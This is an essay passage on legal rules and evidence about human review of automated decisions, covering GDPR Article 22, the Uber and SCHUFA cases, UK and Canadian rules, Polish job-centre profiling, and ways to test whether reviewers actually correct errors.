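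The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. Suppose a bank's software refuses 400 applications a day and an employee clicks "confirm" on each one, which allows 72 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day. If this counts as human involvement, the applicants lose their rights under the article and gain very little in return.

Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close the loophole with guidelines that require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the computer's result would probably fail this test.

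Courts can disagree about whether the same employees' review counts as human decision-making. Drivers complained that Uber had closed their accounts automatically because its software suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's claim that employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed in several of the cases, because Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. The drivers' rights under Article 22 therefore depended on evidence about how Uber's staff worked, which the drivers had not seen for themselves.

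A human can also get involved too late to make a difference. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase some of her data. SCHUFA described in general terms how its scoring worked but treated the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Someone at the bank might have been involved, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

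The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score could be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, could say that it had not decided anything, while the bank could say that it could not explain the score.

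The process therefore still falls under Article 22 if a bank employee reliably follows the score. Under the ruling, the test is what determines the result rather than whether a person is present, which is a big improvement. But "strongly" is a standard, and it makes an agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60%, the same score might be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers did not treat its scores as the sole deciding factor.

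Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. An employee who only clicks "confirm" is not meaningfully involved, but courts and regulators still have to decide how much involvement is enough.

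Since February 2026, the Act has also generally let British organisations automate significant decisions, as long as they tell people about them and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A lender that openly automates its decisions now has less reason to hire a token reviewer, but applicants have lost the general presumption against automation.

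### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board, a Canadian cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. Officials complete a questionnaire about each system, and their answers place it at one of four levels, which determines the rules that apply.

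| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or no impact; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate impact; probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High impact; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high impact; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Requirements such as outside review and explanations to the public generally become stricter at higher levels. But the rule on who makes the final decision changes only once, between Levels II and III, so the graded scheme contains a bright line. Unlike Article 22, this line depends on how much harm the decision could do.

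A scoring deduction can move a system across this line. A raw score of up to 50% puts a system at Level II, and 51% to 75% puts it at Level III. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, the questionnaire takes 15% off the raw score. A system that starts at 55% then falls to Level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but less so if the department has mainly become better at answering the questionnaire.

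Canada's immigration department uses software that can find that a straightforward application for some visitor visas meets the eligibility requirements, but only an officer can refuse an application. This puts human attention where an applicant has the most to lose. It doesn't help applicants whose files wait in a queue because the software did not classify them as straightforward, and an officer might treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign.

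### Whether review changes anything

If the safety driver of a robotaxi looks away for three seconds at 30 miles per hour, the car travels 40 metres unsupervised. Reviewing the video the next day can't prevent a crash. A bank employee can stop for lunch halfway through a loan application without harming the applicant, and a second employee can reverse a bad refusal a week later. The important test of office review is whether it corrects wrong decisions.

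A low rate of corrections is often a warning sign. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff were often short of time and sometimes worried about having to justify a change.

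This rate can't prove that the review was useless, because the software might have been right almost every time. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, r the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Reviewers then change a share of

e × r + (1 − e) × w

of all decisions. If e is 1%, r is 50% and w is 0.1%, they change about 0.6%. If e is 10% and r is only 5%, they also change about 0.6%. The first group of reviewers catches half of the errors, and the second misses 19 out of 20.

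An organisation can tell these cases apart by planting errors. If it adds 200 files with known mistakes to the ordinary workload and the reviewers correct 10 of them, r is about 5%. A regulator could require this test before accepting that human involvement is meaningful, which would be fairer to both sides than asking whether a reviewer spent 72 seconds or five minutes on a file. The test covers only mistakes that somebody has thought to plant, so it could miss a subtle bias in the software.

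Ben Green makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so a human reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. This seems a sensible burden of proof, though it could delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they would replace.

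A remote assistant's work can fall on either side of this difference. When a stopped car sends a question about a bag, the assistant can take a few extra seconds to answer, and the company can measure accuracy with planted questions. If the assistant has to notice a cyclist in front of a moving car, a good score on those questions is little evidence that they would react in time.
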